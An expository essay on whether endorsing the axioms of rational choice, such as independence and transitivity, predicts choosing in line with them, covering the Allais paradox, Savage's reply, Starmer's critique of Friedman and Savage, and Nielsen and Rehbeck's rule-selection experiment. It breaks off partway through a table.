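# Does Endorsing the Axioms of Rational Choice Predict Choosing Consistently With Them?

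## Choice axioms and the Allais paradox

Much of decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose, rests on axioms. These are rules that a person's choices, taken together, must satisfy to count as consistent. Transitivity, for example, requires that someone who chooses tea over coffee, and coffee over juice, not choose juice over tea. Such rules are hard to disagree with, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count at least six decades of experiments in which people break them. Agreeing with a rule may therefore be quite separate from following it. The best-known dispute about this dates from 1952 and concerns two problems that the French economist Maurice Allais devised about choices under risk.

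### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Getting $30 for sure is also a lottery, with a single prize that has probability 1.

The standard theory of choice between lotteries is expected utility theory. It assigns each amount *x* a number *u*(*x*), the utility of that amount, which may differ from person to person. To value a lottery *p*, multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add up:

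U(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person then chooses the lottery with the highest total. Utility need not be proportional to money. If *u*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, the 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the sure $30 has about 5.5. This person takes the $30 even though the risky option pays $50 on average. Economists call this risk aversion, and it is not inconsistent.

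The usual justification for multiplying and adding, rather than combining prizes and probabilities in some other way, is a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first version in 1947, and *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) sets out a later one with three axioms. The first is that the person can rank any two lotteries and the ranking is transitive. The second is that the ranking is continuous, which means roughly that no prize is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The third is that the ranking satisfies independence, explained below. A person satisfies all three axioms exactly when she ranks lotteries by expected utility for some function *u*. Anyone who rejects the formula must therefore reject at least one of the axioms.

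### The axioms in words and symbols

The notation p ≻ q means that the person chooses p when the options are p and q. Nielsen and Rehbeck use it for the six axioms in their experiment, and most of the definitions below follow theirs.

Transitivity applies to lotteries just as it does to drinks. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks p from a menu of p, q and r to still pick p when r is removed. First-order stochastic dominance requires a person to choose p over q if p is at least as likely as q to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to do so for some amount. For example, an even chance of $20 or $5 dominates an even chance of $20 or $4.

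The mixture λp + (1−λ)r gives a person lottery p with probability λ and lottery r otherwise. Independence requires that mixing p and q with the same r, in the same proportion, leave the choice between them unchanged. For example, suppose someone prefers $10 for sure to a coin flip for $25. Mixing each option half and half with getting nothing produces a 50% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $25, and independence requires her to choose the 50% chance of $10.

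Branch independence says that if two mixtures share a part, replacing that part with another in both mixtures should not change which one a person prefers. The same woman prefers a 50% chance of $10 to a 25% chance of $25. Both options include a 50% chance of nothing. If that part pays $10 instead, she chooses between $10 for sure and a lottery with a 25% chance of $25, a 50% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of nothing. Branch independence requires her to choose the sure $10.

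The sure-thing principle applies the same idea to events instead of stated probabilities. Savage introduced it in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrats won, and so decides to buy without waiting for the result. Apart from the ordering of options, Savage knew of no principle outside logic that people accept so readily. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, object that the story fits the formal axiom badly, since the businessman compares two options and the axiom involves four. Their own example is a race between horses A, B and C. One bet pays $100 if A wins, and another pays $100 if B wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if C wins, someone who preferred the bet on A must still prefer it, because a win for C pays the same under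 either bet.

The remaining term, "consistency", refers to two different axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck use it to mean making the same choice when the same pair comes up again. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) uses it to mean treating lotteries with identical payoff probabilities alike, however the experimenter describes them. For example, a 20% chance of $10 is the same lottery as two mutually exclusive 10% chances of $10.

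| Axiom | In symbols | Fewest choices that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | p ≻ q and q ≻ r ⇒ p ≻ r | 3 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | p chosen from {p, q, r} ⇒ p chosen from {p, q} | 2 |
| First-order stochastic dominance | Pr(p pays ≥ x) ≥ Pr(q pays ≥ x) for all x, with > for some x ⇒ p ≻ q | 1 |
| Independence | p ≻ q ⇒ λp + (1−λ)r ≻ λq + (1−λ)r, for 0 < λ < 1 | 2 |
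| Branch independence | λp + (1−λ)r ≻ λq + (1−λ)r ⇒ the same with any s in place of r on both sides | 2 |
| Sure-thing principle | f, g agree outside event B; f′, g′ agree outside B; f = f′ and g = g′ on B; then f ≻ g ⇒ f′ ≻ g′ | 2 |
| Consistency (repetition) | p ≻ q ⇒ p ≻ q next time | 2 |
| Consistency (same probabilities) | p and p′ pay each amount with equal probability; then p ≻ q ⇒ p′ ≻ q | 2 |

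Most of these axioms constrain a set of choices, so a single choice seldom breaks one by itself. Dominance is the exception. A person who is indifferent between p and q may pick p today and q tomorrow, and so appear to break the repetition axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify such cases. Savage considered testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one option and seeing whether the person always chooses the option with the bonus, but he was not satisfied with this test because the tester must already know what counts as tiny.

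### Allais's two problems

Allais set his problems in French francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, puts these at roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million at the exchange rate Savage used. Savage's own version keeps the probabilities but raises the prizes to $500,000 and $2,500,000:

| Problem | Option | Prizes and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
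| 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for sure |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; $500,000 with 0.89; nothing with 0.01 |
| 2 | Gamble 3 | $500,000 with probability 0.11; nothing with 0.89 |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; nothing with 0.90 |

Many people choose Gamble 1, since a shot at a much larger fortune does not make up for even a small risk of ending with nothing. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4, since the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large. Both reasons sound sensible. Now suppose that someone who chooses this way has a utility function *u*. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means

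u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides:

0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means

0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(0) from both sides:

0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000).

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices, however cautious the person is. Pawitan and Lee point out that risk aversion can explain choosing Gamble 1 on its own, since a cautious person may turn down Gamble 2 even though it is worth $695,000 on average. Choosing Gambles 1 and 3 is consistent with expected utility, and so is choosing 2 and 4. Choosing 1 and 4 is the Allais pattern, which violates expected utility. Choosing 2 and 3 violates it in the opposite direction, but was much rarer in the early experiments. Mongin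 reports that five studies between 1968 and 1979 found violation rates from 27% to 61%.

To find which axiom is at fault, let L be a lottery that pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Gamble 2 can then be written as an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 1 as an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of $500,000. The second problem keeps the 11% parts, but the shared 89% pays nothing. The two problems differ only in the part their options share, and independence requires that this part not affect the choice. Written this way, the problems are also a direct case of branch independence. This argument assumes that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. As Mongin notes, a person could in principle keep independence and give up that assumption instead, though most decision theorists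 have blamed independence.

### Savage's hundred tickets and Allais's reply

In May 1952 the leading figures in the young field met in Paris to discuss decisions under risk. By Mongin's account, nearly everyone there, including Allais, already agreed that expected utility described real people poorly. They argued about whether a rational person should follow it. Savage told the conference that nobody would want to violate his axioms deliberately, and he and Milton Friedman used this idea in an argument for expected utility that same year. On the sidelines of the meeting, Allais gave Savage one or more choice problems, which are commonly thought to have included the pair above.

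Savage reports that he immediately chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. He later came to look at them another way. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

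If a ticket from 12 to 100 comes up, the choice makes no difference in either problem. For tickets 1 to 11, the two problems are identical. In both, the choice is between keeping a gift of $500,000 and giving it up for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would keep the gift, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In doing so, he wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

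The sure-thing principle does not determine which choice to change. Savage could also have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which Pawitan and Lee argue would have been more consistent. If Gamble 3 paid nothing on ticket 1, Gamble 4 would clearly be better, and they argue that changing one ticket in a hundred should hardly reverse that preference. In their view, the same reasoning favours Gamble 2 over Gamble 1, and people resist it there only because the one ticket turns a near-certainty into a certainty. They base this argument on Savage's continuity axiom, but admit that it follows the axiom's spirit more than its form. The axiom guarantees that some sufficiently small change leaves a preference intact, but does not imply that 1% is small enough.

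Allais thought the original pattern needed no correction. In his view, a very prudent person has good reason to take a large sum for sure, and equally good reason to take more risk when both options are very likely to pay nothing. He also denied that the parts of a lottery can be valued separately. For him, the value of an 11% chance of a fortune depends on whether the other 89% pays the same fortune or nothing. His abstract definition of rationality required only that a person order the options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect dominance. Mongin observes that these conditions are too weak to yield expected utility. They also permit the Allais pattern without giving it any positive support.

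Ole Hagen made a more technical reply to the ticket table in 1972, and Allais took it up in 1979. If the ten winning tickets of Gamble 4 are moved from 2–11 to 91–100, its probabilities stay the same. But the two problems no longer match after crossing out the tickets on which the options agree, so the sure-thing principle no longer links the two choices. Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason, which seems too harsh. Someone who goes by probabilities alone, as Allais wanted, does not care which ticket numbers win, and so has no reason to object to moving the winning tickets back. But Savage did need the extra assumption that it doesn't matter which tickets win if the probabilities are the same, which is the "same probabilities" version of consistency in the table of axioms.

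### Endorsing, adhering and violating

Endorsing an axiom means judging that one's choices should satisfy it, as Savage did with the sure-thing principle. A person can show endorsement by assenting to the axiom or by having her choices made for her according to it. Adhering to an axiom means choosing in a way that satisfies it, for whatever reason. For example, a person who always takes the option more likely to pay something will choose Gamble 1 (100% against 99%) and Gamble 3 (11% against 10%), and so adheres to the sure-thing principle even if she has never heard of it.

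A violation is a choice, or a set of choices, that the axiom rules out. It is deliberate if the person knows that the axiom rules the choices out and makes or keeps them anyway. Allais defended deliberate violations by prudent people. A violation is a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the axiom and what it implies for those choices. This is close to the definition in Nielsen and Rehbeck, who drew on Savage's remark about correcting an error. Savage's own first pair of answers was a mistake in this sense, not a deliberate violation.

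Savage granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be mistaken, but he used an example without risk to show a sense in which they can be. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling next to the price of the car. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. He notices that two of his own judgements conflict, and he gives one of them up.

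He might have given up the other one. Savage allowed for this with the axioms too, saying that anyone who still holds to a conflicting pair of preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. Choices alone do not show whether a person would revise the preferences or the principle. Two people can both pick Gambles 1 and 4, yet on seeing the ticket table one would change an answer and the other would keep both. Before they see the table, neither has violated the axiom deliberately, and only the one who would change an answer has made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck would call the other person's violation an intentional deviation, a term they apply whether or not the person is aware of the conflict. The term is therefore broader than "deliberate violation", which requires awareness.

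## The argument from appeal to behaviour, and what it leaves out

A person can violate an axiom without doing so deliberately, as Savage did in Paris. Friedman and Savage (1952), in *The expected-utility hypothesis and the measurability of utility*, argued that people probably do not violate axioms they would not violate deliberately, and took this as evidence for expected utility theory. The economist Chris Starmer objected that this argument lacks a premise. He quotes and criticises it in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology* (2004), and calls it "questionable and, at best, incomplete" in *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues* (2005).

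### Appeal as indirect evidence

Friedman and Savage treated expected utility as an empirical hypothesis about what people do. In a 1948 paper, they applied it to familiar facts about gambling and insurance. The same person may insure a house and buy lottery tickets, which looks odd because insurance reduces risk and lottery tickets add to it. They showed that one utility function can produce both choices if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last over some ranges of wealth and more over others. Starmer classes this evidence as mostly direct, meaning that it comes from the domain the theory is supposed to explain. Direct evidence was scarce, so in their 1952 paper they turned to indirect evidence, from outside that domain.

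The main indirect evidence for expected utility theory was the plausibility of its axioms. This is puzzling at first, because the axioms are logically equivalent to the expected utility formula and so should be no more plausible than it is. Starmer quotes the answer that the axioms bring to mind many implications which anyone can check by "casual observation", and that such checks had repeatedly failed to contradict the theory.

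Starmer accepts that the axioms make implications visible. Someone could look at the formula for a long time without seeing that it makes the shared part of two lotteries irrelevant, but this is explicit in the independence axiom. He doubts that casual observation can test much. To test transitivity, an observer must see the same person choose between *a* and *b*, between *b* and *c*, and between *a* and *c*, and people seldom face all three choices in everyday life. If casual observation instead means imagining one's own choices, a person already convinced that she would not violate transitivity will tend to imagine herself obeying it, so her imagined choices add no independent evidence.

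In their 1952 paper, Friedman and Savage also argue more directly from the axioms' appeal, calling them "introspectively very appealing" and trying to persuade the reader that each "is not one he would deliberately violate". Paul Samuelson's defence of independence from the same year, which Starmer summarises, helps to explain why a reader might agree. Suppose you must choose between two options, and a coin toss decides what you get. On tails, both options give you the same prize, so you will not care which one you picked. On heads, one option gives you *q* and the other gives you *r*. Heads and tails cannot both happen, so the prize on tails cannot make the prize on heads more enjoyable, the way butter makes bread more enjoyable. It seems to follow that your choice should depend only on whether you prefer *q* or *r*.

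From this appeal the two men drew "some reason for supposing that people do actually tend to avoid flagrant violation".

### The missing premise

Starmer separates the judgement that one would not deliberately violate an axiom from the prediction that one will probably satisfy it. The argument can be laid out as follows:

1. The axioms appeal to people who consider them.
2. A person who finds an axiom appealing accepts it as one she would not deliberately violate.
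3. People rarely act against principles that they believe they would not deliberately violate.
4. So people probably choose in accordance with each axiom.
5. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as expected utility theory predicts.
6. So the theory probably predicts what people choose, including what they choose in markets.

Starmer added step 3. Friedman and Savage go directly from step 2 to step 4, which does not follow from step 2 alone. Step 3 is a factual claim, so someone has to show that it is true, or at least plausible.

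Two smaller gaps would remain even then. First, step 4 concerns each axiom separately, while step 5 requires all of them together. If a person satisfies each of three axioms in 90% of cases, and the failures are independent, she satisfies all three in only 73%. Second, step 6 extends the conclusion from readers of an economics journal, who have just considered the axioms, to people buying insurance who have never heard of them.

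A psychological theory in which people's beliefs about how they should choose govern their choices would support step 3, if there were good evidence for it. Starmer points out that this defence would fit badly with Friedman's own methodology. The 1948 paper insists that people only behave *as if* they calculated expected utilities, and that accurate prediction is the only test that matters, which leaves little room for defending the theory by describing what goes on in people's heads. The psychology probably wouldn't help either. Models of how people decide often have them use shortcuts that trade accuracy against effort, and Starmer sees no reason to expect the resulting choices to be as coherent as expected utility requires.

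Step 3 might instead be an empirical regularity with no theory behind it. Against this, Starmer cites Savage's own first answers to Allais and an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die, while under D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. If the groups were alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently had they read the other description.

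Neither example settles whether step 3 is true. Savage is one man, and step 3 allows exceptions, since it is worded with "rarely". The disease experiment shows that people break the very basic rule that a change of description alone should not change a choice. Starmer reasonably assumes that most people accept this rule, but the subjects in the figures he reports were not asked whether they did. To test step 3 properly, an experimenter needs to record both whether a person endorses a rule and how that same person chooses.

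Starmer also considers whether markets could supply the link between the axioms' appeal and people's behaviour. Suppose someone owns *q* and prefers *q* to *r*, *r* to *s*, and *s* to *q*. She will pay a little to swap *q* for *s*, then *s* for *r*, then *r* for *q*, and end up with what she started with, minus the three payments. If people lose money this way when they trade, they may learn to be consistent. But Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden showed in 2001 that a person can violate most of the standard axioms and still be safe from such exploitation. There is better evidence for a narrower effect. People usually demand much more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and this gap tends to shrink over repeated auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. One explanation is that people who bid too cautiously miss good trades and adjust.

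Starmer thinks this link is too weak as it stands, and it has a further problem. If traders lose money by violating an axiom, they lose it whether or not they find the axiom appealing. An axiom's appeal would therefore be evidence about market behaviour only if the appealing axioms were also the ones that traders lose money by violating, which needs a separate argument.

The gap matters for how economists choose between theories. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to explain results like the Allais pattern, replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). Suppose *w*(0.5) is 0.4 and *w*(0.25) is 0.25. Then a 50% chance of $10 gets a total weight of 0.4, but a 25% chance of $10 plus a 25% chance of $9.99 gets 0.5, so the formula ranks the plainly worse lottery higher. To prevent this, the theory assumes that people first discard any dominated option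 they detect. But the formula can still rank the worse lottery above some third lottery, and the third above the better one, which produces a cycle. As Starmer recounts, the economist John Quiggin called this an "undesirable result". Starmer later tested experimentally for this kind of cycle and reports very strong evidence of it. He objects to treating economists' preference for theories with appealing axioms as evidence about behaviour, but not to the preference itself, which may even help research.

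### Deliberate and unintended violations

Step 3 is easier to examine if one splits the violations that endorsers commit into two kinds. Among people who endorse an axiom,

violation rate = rate of deliberate violations + rate of unintended violations.

Every violation that is not deliberate counts as unintended. If endorsers are right that they would not deliberately violate the axiom, then all their violations are unintended. Steps 1 and 2 place no limit on how often these occur, so the violation rate could be 1% or 60%.

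If they saw the conflict, some people who violate an axiom unintentionally would keep their choices and give up the axiom, so not every unintended violation is a mistake. But until they see the conflict, even these people can sincerely say they would never violate the axiom on purpose.

### Five bridging premises

For endorsement to bring a person's choices into line with an axiom, several things have to go right. They are the bridging premises that step 3 compresses into one:

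1. She means the axiom to cover this case, described as the experimenter describes it.
2. She notices that it applies.
3. She works out what it requires.
4. She carries the choice out without error.
5. She lets the axiom prevail over competing motives.

The first premise is easy to overlook because the mathematics tends to obscure it. Samuelson's coin toss has two stages, first the coin and then *q* or *r*, whereas Allais's problems give only final prizes and their overall probabilities. Applying independence to Allais's problems requires the assumption, discussed in the previous section, that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to its one-stage counterpart. According to Mongin, the 1952 paper alludes to this assumption in a single passage. Someone might therefore endorse independence for coin tosses and sincerely deny that it applies to Gambles 1 to 4. If their choices in those gambles violated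 independence, the experimenter would record a violation by an endorser, even though the subject saw the two questions as unrelated.

Violations are also hard to notice, because most axioms concern several choices and people usually make choices one at a time. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, quote Kahneman and Tversky's remark that people often have no opportunity to discover that their preferences could violate rules they wish to obey. Savage discovered his own violation because Allais had put the two problems side by side and Savage knew the theory.

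Working out what the axiom requires may take some skill. In Allais's problems, one has to rewrite the options to see the part they share. A person can also know a method and misapply it. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853. The sum is 26,843, so her answer is wrong by her own standards of arithmetic. A subject who reaches the correct conclusion can still press the wrong button or confuse the left option with the right.

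The last premise concerns motives. Savage still felt drawn to Gamble 4 after he had decided against it, and another person might have given in. Giving in would be a deliberate violation of the axiom, so a sincere promise to avoid deliberate violations would guarantee this premise, but no other premise from 2 to 5.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how quickly small failures add up. An endorser faces many pairs of problems like Allais's. Her untutored preferences, the ones she would act on if she had never thought about the axiom, conflict with it in half of the pairs. She means the axiom to cover every pair, so the first premise holds. She succeeds at each of the four later steps 90% of the time, and if any step fails, she acts on her untutored preferences. Where there is no conflict, she satisfies the axiom anyway.

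She gets through all four steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656. Her violation rate is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.172,

or about 17%. She endorses the axiom without reservation and is good at every step, and she still violates it in about one case in six. Other success rates give:

| Success rate at each step | All four steps succeed | Cases ending in violation |
|---|---|---|
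| 99% | 96% | 2% |
| 95% | 81% | 9% |
| 90% | 66% | 17% |
| 80% | 41% | 30% |
| 70% | 24% | 38% |

If, as she says, she would never violate the axiom deliberately, then the step about competing motives always succeeds and only three steps can fail. The violation rate falls only from 17.2% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 13.6%, because most of the violations were not deliberate.

Multiplying the four rates assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which may well be wrong. A tired subject, for example, may be more likely both to fail to notice the axiom and to press the wrong button. She would violate the axiom in only 5% of cases if she failed at every step in the same 10% of cases, and in 20% if she never failed at more than one step in the same case. The example also leaves out slips that turn a consistent pair of choices into an inconsistent one, which would add violations where her untutored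 preferences agree with the axiom.

### From an axiom to a particular choice

"Working out what it requires" can be difficult even when the arithmetic is right, because an axiom can show that choices are inconsistent without determining which to change, as with Savage's two answers. Dietrich and colleagues give a case with three options, in which a person chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. Reversing any one of these choices makes the set transitive. So even if all five bridging premises held, endorsement would predict only that the person's choices are consistent, not which options they choose.

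It is also unclear how accepting an axiom leads anyone to have preferences that satisfy it, a doubt the philosopher John Broome raised in 2013. He distinguishes a requirement of rationality, which limits what attitudes may go together, from a rule of reasoning, which a person follows to get from some attitudes to a new one. Accepting a requirement does not supply a rule for meeting it, and believing that a rule would be useful does not make its steps seem right. In Broome's account reasoning can also only add attitudes, but someone with circular preferences needs to lose one of them.

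Dietrich and colleagues ask whether Savage's correction survives these objections, and reconstruct it in four stages, with the hundred tickets from the previous section:

1. Savage starts with the preferences he formed when Allais gave him only prizes and probabilities: Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. Looking at the table of tickets, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 on the assumption that a ticket from 1 to 11 comes up. For tickets 12 to 100 he is indifferent. The preference simply comes to him, without reasoning.
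3. He reasons from these attitudes to a new one. Given tickets 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3; given the others, either will do; so, rather Gamble 3.
4. He now has a preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4 and his old preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. The old one disappears.

Dietrich and colleagues answer that Savage's correction does survive. At the third stage he uses a rule that seems right to him and reasons about the gambles themselves, without the premise "Rationality requires me to satisfy the sure-thing principle". No reasoning removes the old preference at the fourth stage, but Savage never claimed that it did. He wrote of a circle of three preferences that, on inspection, "at least one of them is not a preference at all". Dietrich and colleagues take the removal to be an automatic process that he observes in himself but does not carry out. A person can therefore come to satisfy an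 axiom partly by reasoning.

This supports the bridging premises less than it may seem to. Another person could go through the same three stages and end up with only her original preference. Or she might lose that preference while looking at the tickets and recover it on going back to the bare probabilities. The two descriptions draw attention to different comparisons. With the probabilities, one compares a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which feels like no difference, whereas with the tickets one compares a small chance of nothing with no chance at all, which feels like a large difference. Dietrich and colleagues find nothing in Savage's account to show that one comparison is correct and the other an error. He had full information about each gamble both times. In their view, he kept the preference he formed with the tickets because he approved of that way of describing the problem,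 as other people may not. His approval is unsurprising, since he had built his theory on that description.

### From adherence back to endorsement

The 1948 paper gives a reason to doubt that following the axioms reveals endorsement of them. If people only choose *as if* they calculated expected utilities, they can satisfy the axioms without holding any view about them. Their choices could come from habit or a simple rule of thumb.

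The worked example shows how little adherence reveals. The endorser satisfies the axiom in 83% of cases. Someone with the same untutored preferences who has never heard of the axiom satisfies it in 50%. Suppose that half of a population endorse the axiom and half do not, and that one person, picked at random, satisfies it in one case. The probability that she endorses it is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.50) ≈ 0.62.

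Before we saw her choices, it was 0.50. Watching her choose in many cases would tell us more, but only because the example gives everyone the same untutored preferences. Outside the example, a person who never violates the axiom may just have preferences that never conflict with it.

### What a modest version can claim

Friedman and Savage's best reply is that critics hold them to more than they said. They offered indirect evidence and wrote of "some reason" to expect that people "tend" to avoid "flagrant" violations, which does not commit them to saying that endorsers rarely violate the axioms. They need only the weaker claim that endorsers satisfy an axiom more often than other people do. This holds comfortably in the worked example, where endorsers satisfy the axiom 83% of the time and other people 50%, although endorsers still violate it in one case out of six.

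They could add that endorsing the axiom could predict consistent choice even if the axiom had no influence on choice. Perhaps transitivity appeals to people because it describes how they already choose. Their untutored preferences would then seldom conflict with it, and the later steps would hardly matter. If they conflict in 10% of cases instead of 50%, the endorser's violation rate drops to about 3%. The axiom's appeal would then result from consistent habits, and it could still be good evidence of them.

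Starmer addresses the modest reading only in a footnote, where he replies that the paper's main argument uses appeal as evidence, so its authors must have meant something substantial. This is a fair interpretation of the paper, but it does not refute the modest claim, since weak evidence is still evidence. The claim's importance depends on how weak the evidence is. If each of the four steps succeeded only half the time, the endorser would satisfy the axiom in 53% of cases against 50% for everyone else, and an economist would learn almost nothing from her endorsement. Introspection cannot settle whether endorsement is weak or substantial evidence, so an experimenter has to record which axioms people endorse and then count how often they violate them.

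The word "flagrant" limits the claim further. A flagrant violation is presumably one that is obvious at a glance, such as taking $4 when $5 is on offer. In such cases people see almost automatically that the rule applies and what it requires, so to comply they need little more than a sincere unwillingness to violate it deliberately. But the axiom in dispute was independence, which Starmer describes as the source of most of the theory's empirical content, and violations of it can be very hard to see, even for someone who knows the axioms as well as Savage did.

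## How endorsement is measured, and what exactly people endorse

The simplest way to find out whether people endorse an axiom is to ask them. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson had people rate their agreement with written rules from zero to ten. But people lose nothing by rating a rule highly, and it is easy to agree with one that sounds sensible. Nielsen and Rehbeck made endorsement affect what their subjects earned by using any axiom a subject endorsed to make a choice for her.

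### Letting the axiom choose

Their laboratory experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The instructions called each axiom a "rule" and compared it to an algorithm that uses some of your choices to make another one for you. Each rule appeared as a drawing of coloured circles with a written description underneath. Under transitivity, for example, if you choose black over grey and grey over white, the rule chooses black over white for you. A circle could represent any lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. Subjects did not know which lotteries the colours represented, so they had to judge the rule in general. After at least 30 seconds, they decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves.

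At the end of the session, dice determined which one of a subject's many decisions would count for payment. Suppose the dice picked her decision about independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom about removing an option from a menu:

1. She sees three lotteries and picks her favourite, *p*.
2. Her payment now depends on a choice between *p* and one of the others, *q*.
3. If she selected the rule earlier, it takes *p* for her. If she did not, she chooses between *p* and *q* herself.
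4. Dice determine what the chosen lottery pays.

The experimenters did not tell the participant which rule applied. If she had known, she could have selected a silly rule and then given false answers at the first step to make it produce the lottery she wanted.

The instructions asked subjects to select only rules that were "always best for you". Nielsen and Rehbeck consider this a high bar because other experiments have found that people generally dislike having choices made for them.

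### Control axioms

People might still select a rule for reasons unrelated to its content, because they want to please the experimenter, want to avoid responsibility, or misread the drawing. To see how often this happens, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a control axiom that produces the opposite choice. Under control transitivity, if you choose black over grey and grey over white, the rule gives you white over black. Six "distractor" rules linked unrelated lotteries, which made the pairs harder to notice.

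Each subject therefore judged eighteen rules in random order. The decision about an axiom was separate from the decision about its control, so a subject could select both or neither. Someone who wanted to follow an axiom only in some cases was supposed to select neither and choose for herself. These are the shares of subjects who selected each rule:

| Axiom | Selected the axiom | Selected its control |
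|---|---|---|
| First-order stochastic dominance | 90% | 9% |
| Consistency (repetition) | 85% | 5% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% |

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, an average of about 85% of subjects selected each axiom and 11% selected each control. Sixty percent selected all six axioms, and 39% selected all six and no controls. Only one subject selected all six axioms and all six controls.

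In an online experiment with 500 people, the difference was smaller. For independence, 75% selected the axiom and 25% selected the control. Subjects who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to select the axiom and less likely to select the control, so confusion or inattention probably explains part of the change. If nobody sincerely wants the control axiom, and people who answer at random select each rule half the time, then the 25% rate for the control implies that half of the online subjects answered at random. Those subjects would also account for 25 of the 75 percentage points of support for independence, which would mean that everyone else endorsed it. This rough calculation is surely too neat, but it shows that a raw endorsement rate mixes opinions about the axiom with noise.

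### Rules that are right most of the time

The instructions ask subjects to select a rule only if it is always best for them, but the payments do not quite enforce this. Choosing unaided takes time and effort. Suppose this effort is worth *c* dollars to a subject, the rule picks the lottery she likes less in a share *s* of cases, and each such error costs her *L* dollars. She does better by selecting the rule when

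c > s × L.

The chance that this decision counts for payment multiplies both sides, so it cancels out.

Suppose the rule is wrong for her in 10% of cases and each error costs her $2. (In the experiment's separate lottery questions, the options differed by just under $1.75 in average payoff.) Her expected loss from selecting the rule is 0.10 × $2 = $0.20. If she would pay $0.30 to avoid one more decision at the end of an hour-long session, she should select the rule even though she does not think it always holds.

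Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that deciding takes effort, but they doubt that avoiding it explains much, because it would also lead people to select the control axioms. This argument only rules out effort large enough to outweigh the losses from following a control. If an axiom makes the wrong choice for a subject in 10% of cases, and each wrong choice loses her $2, her expected loss from following it is 20 cents. She would select it to avoid effort she values at 30 cents. The control makes the opposite choice, so it is wrong in the other 90% of cases and her expected loss is $1.80, which is far too much for her to select it. The low selection rates for the controls therefore show that subjects did not accept rules indiscriminately, but not that people who selected an axiom thought it held without exception.

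It is even less clear what it means when a subject does not select a rule. She may reject it, accept it with too many exceptions to let it determine her choice, or not understand the drawing. She may also agree with it so completely that she expects to follow it without help, in which case the experiment wrongly counts her as not endorsing it.

To deal with this last possibility, Nielsen and Rehbeck ran another treatment in which choosing unaided cost $1. A subject who expects to follow the rule anyway should now select it and save the dollar. But so should many people with doubts, because the condition for selecting becomes c + 1 > s × L. With the same $2 loss per error:

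| Share of cases in which the rule is wrong for her | Expected loss | Selects it without the charge if deciding costs her more than | Selects it with the $1 charge if deciding costs her more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 | nothing: she always selects it |
| 10% | $0.20 | $0.20 | nothing: she always selects it |
| 40% | $0.80 | $0.80 | nothing: she always selects it |
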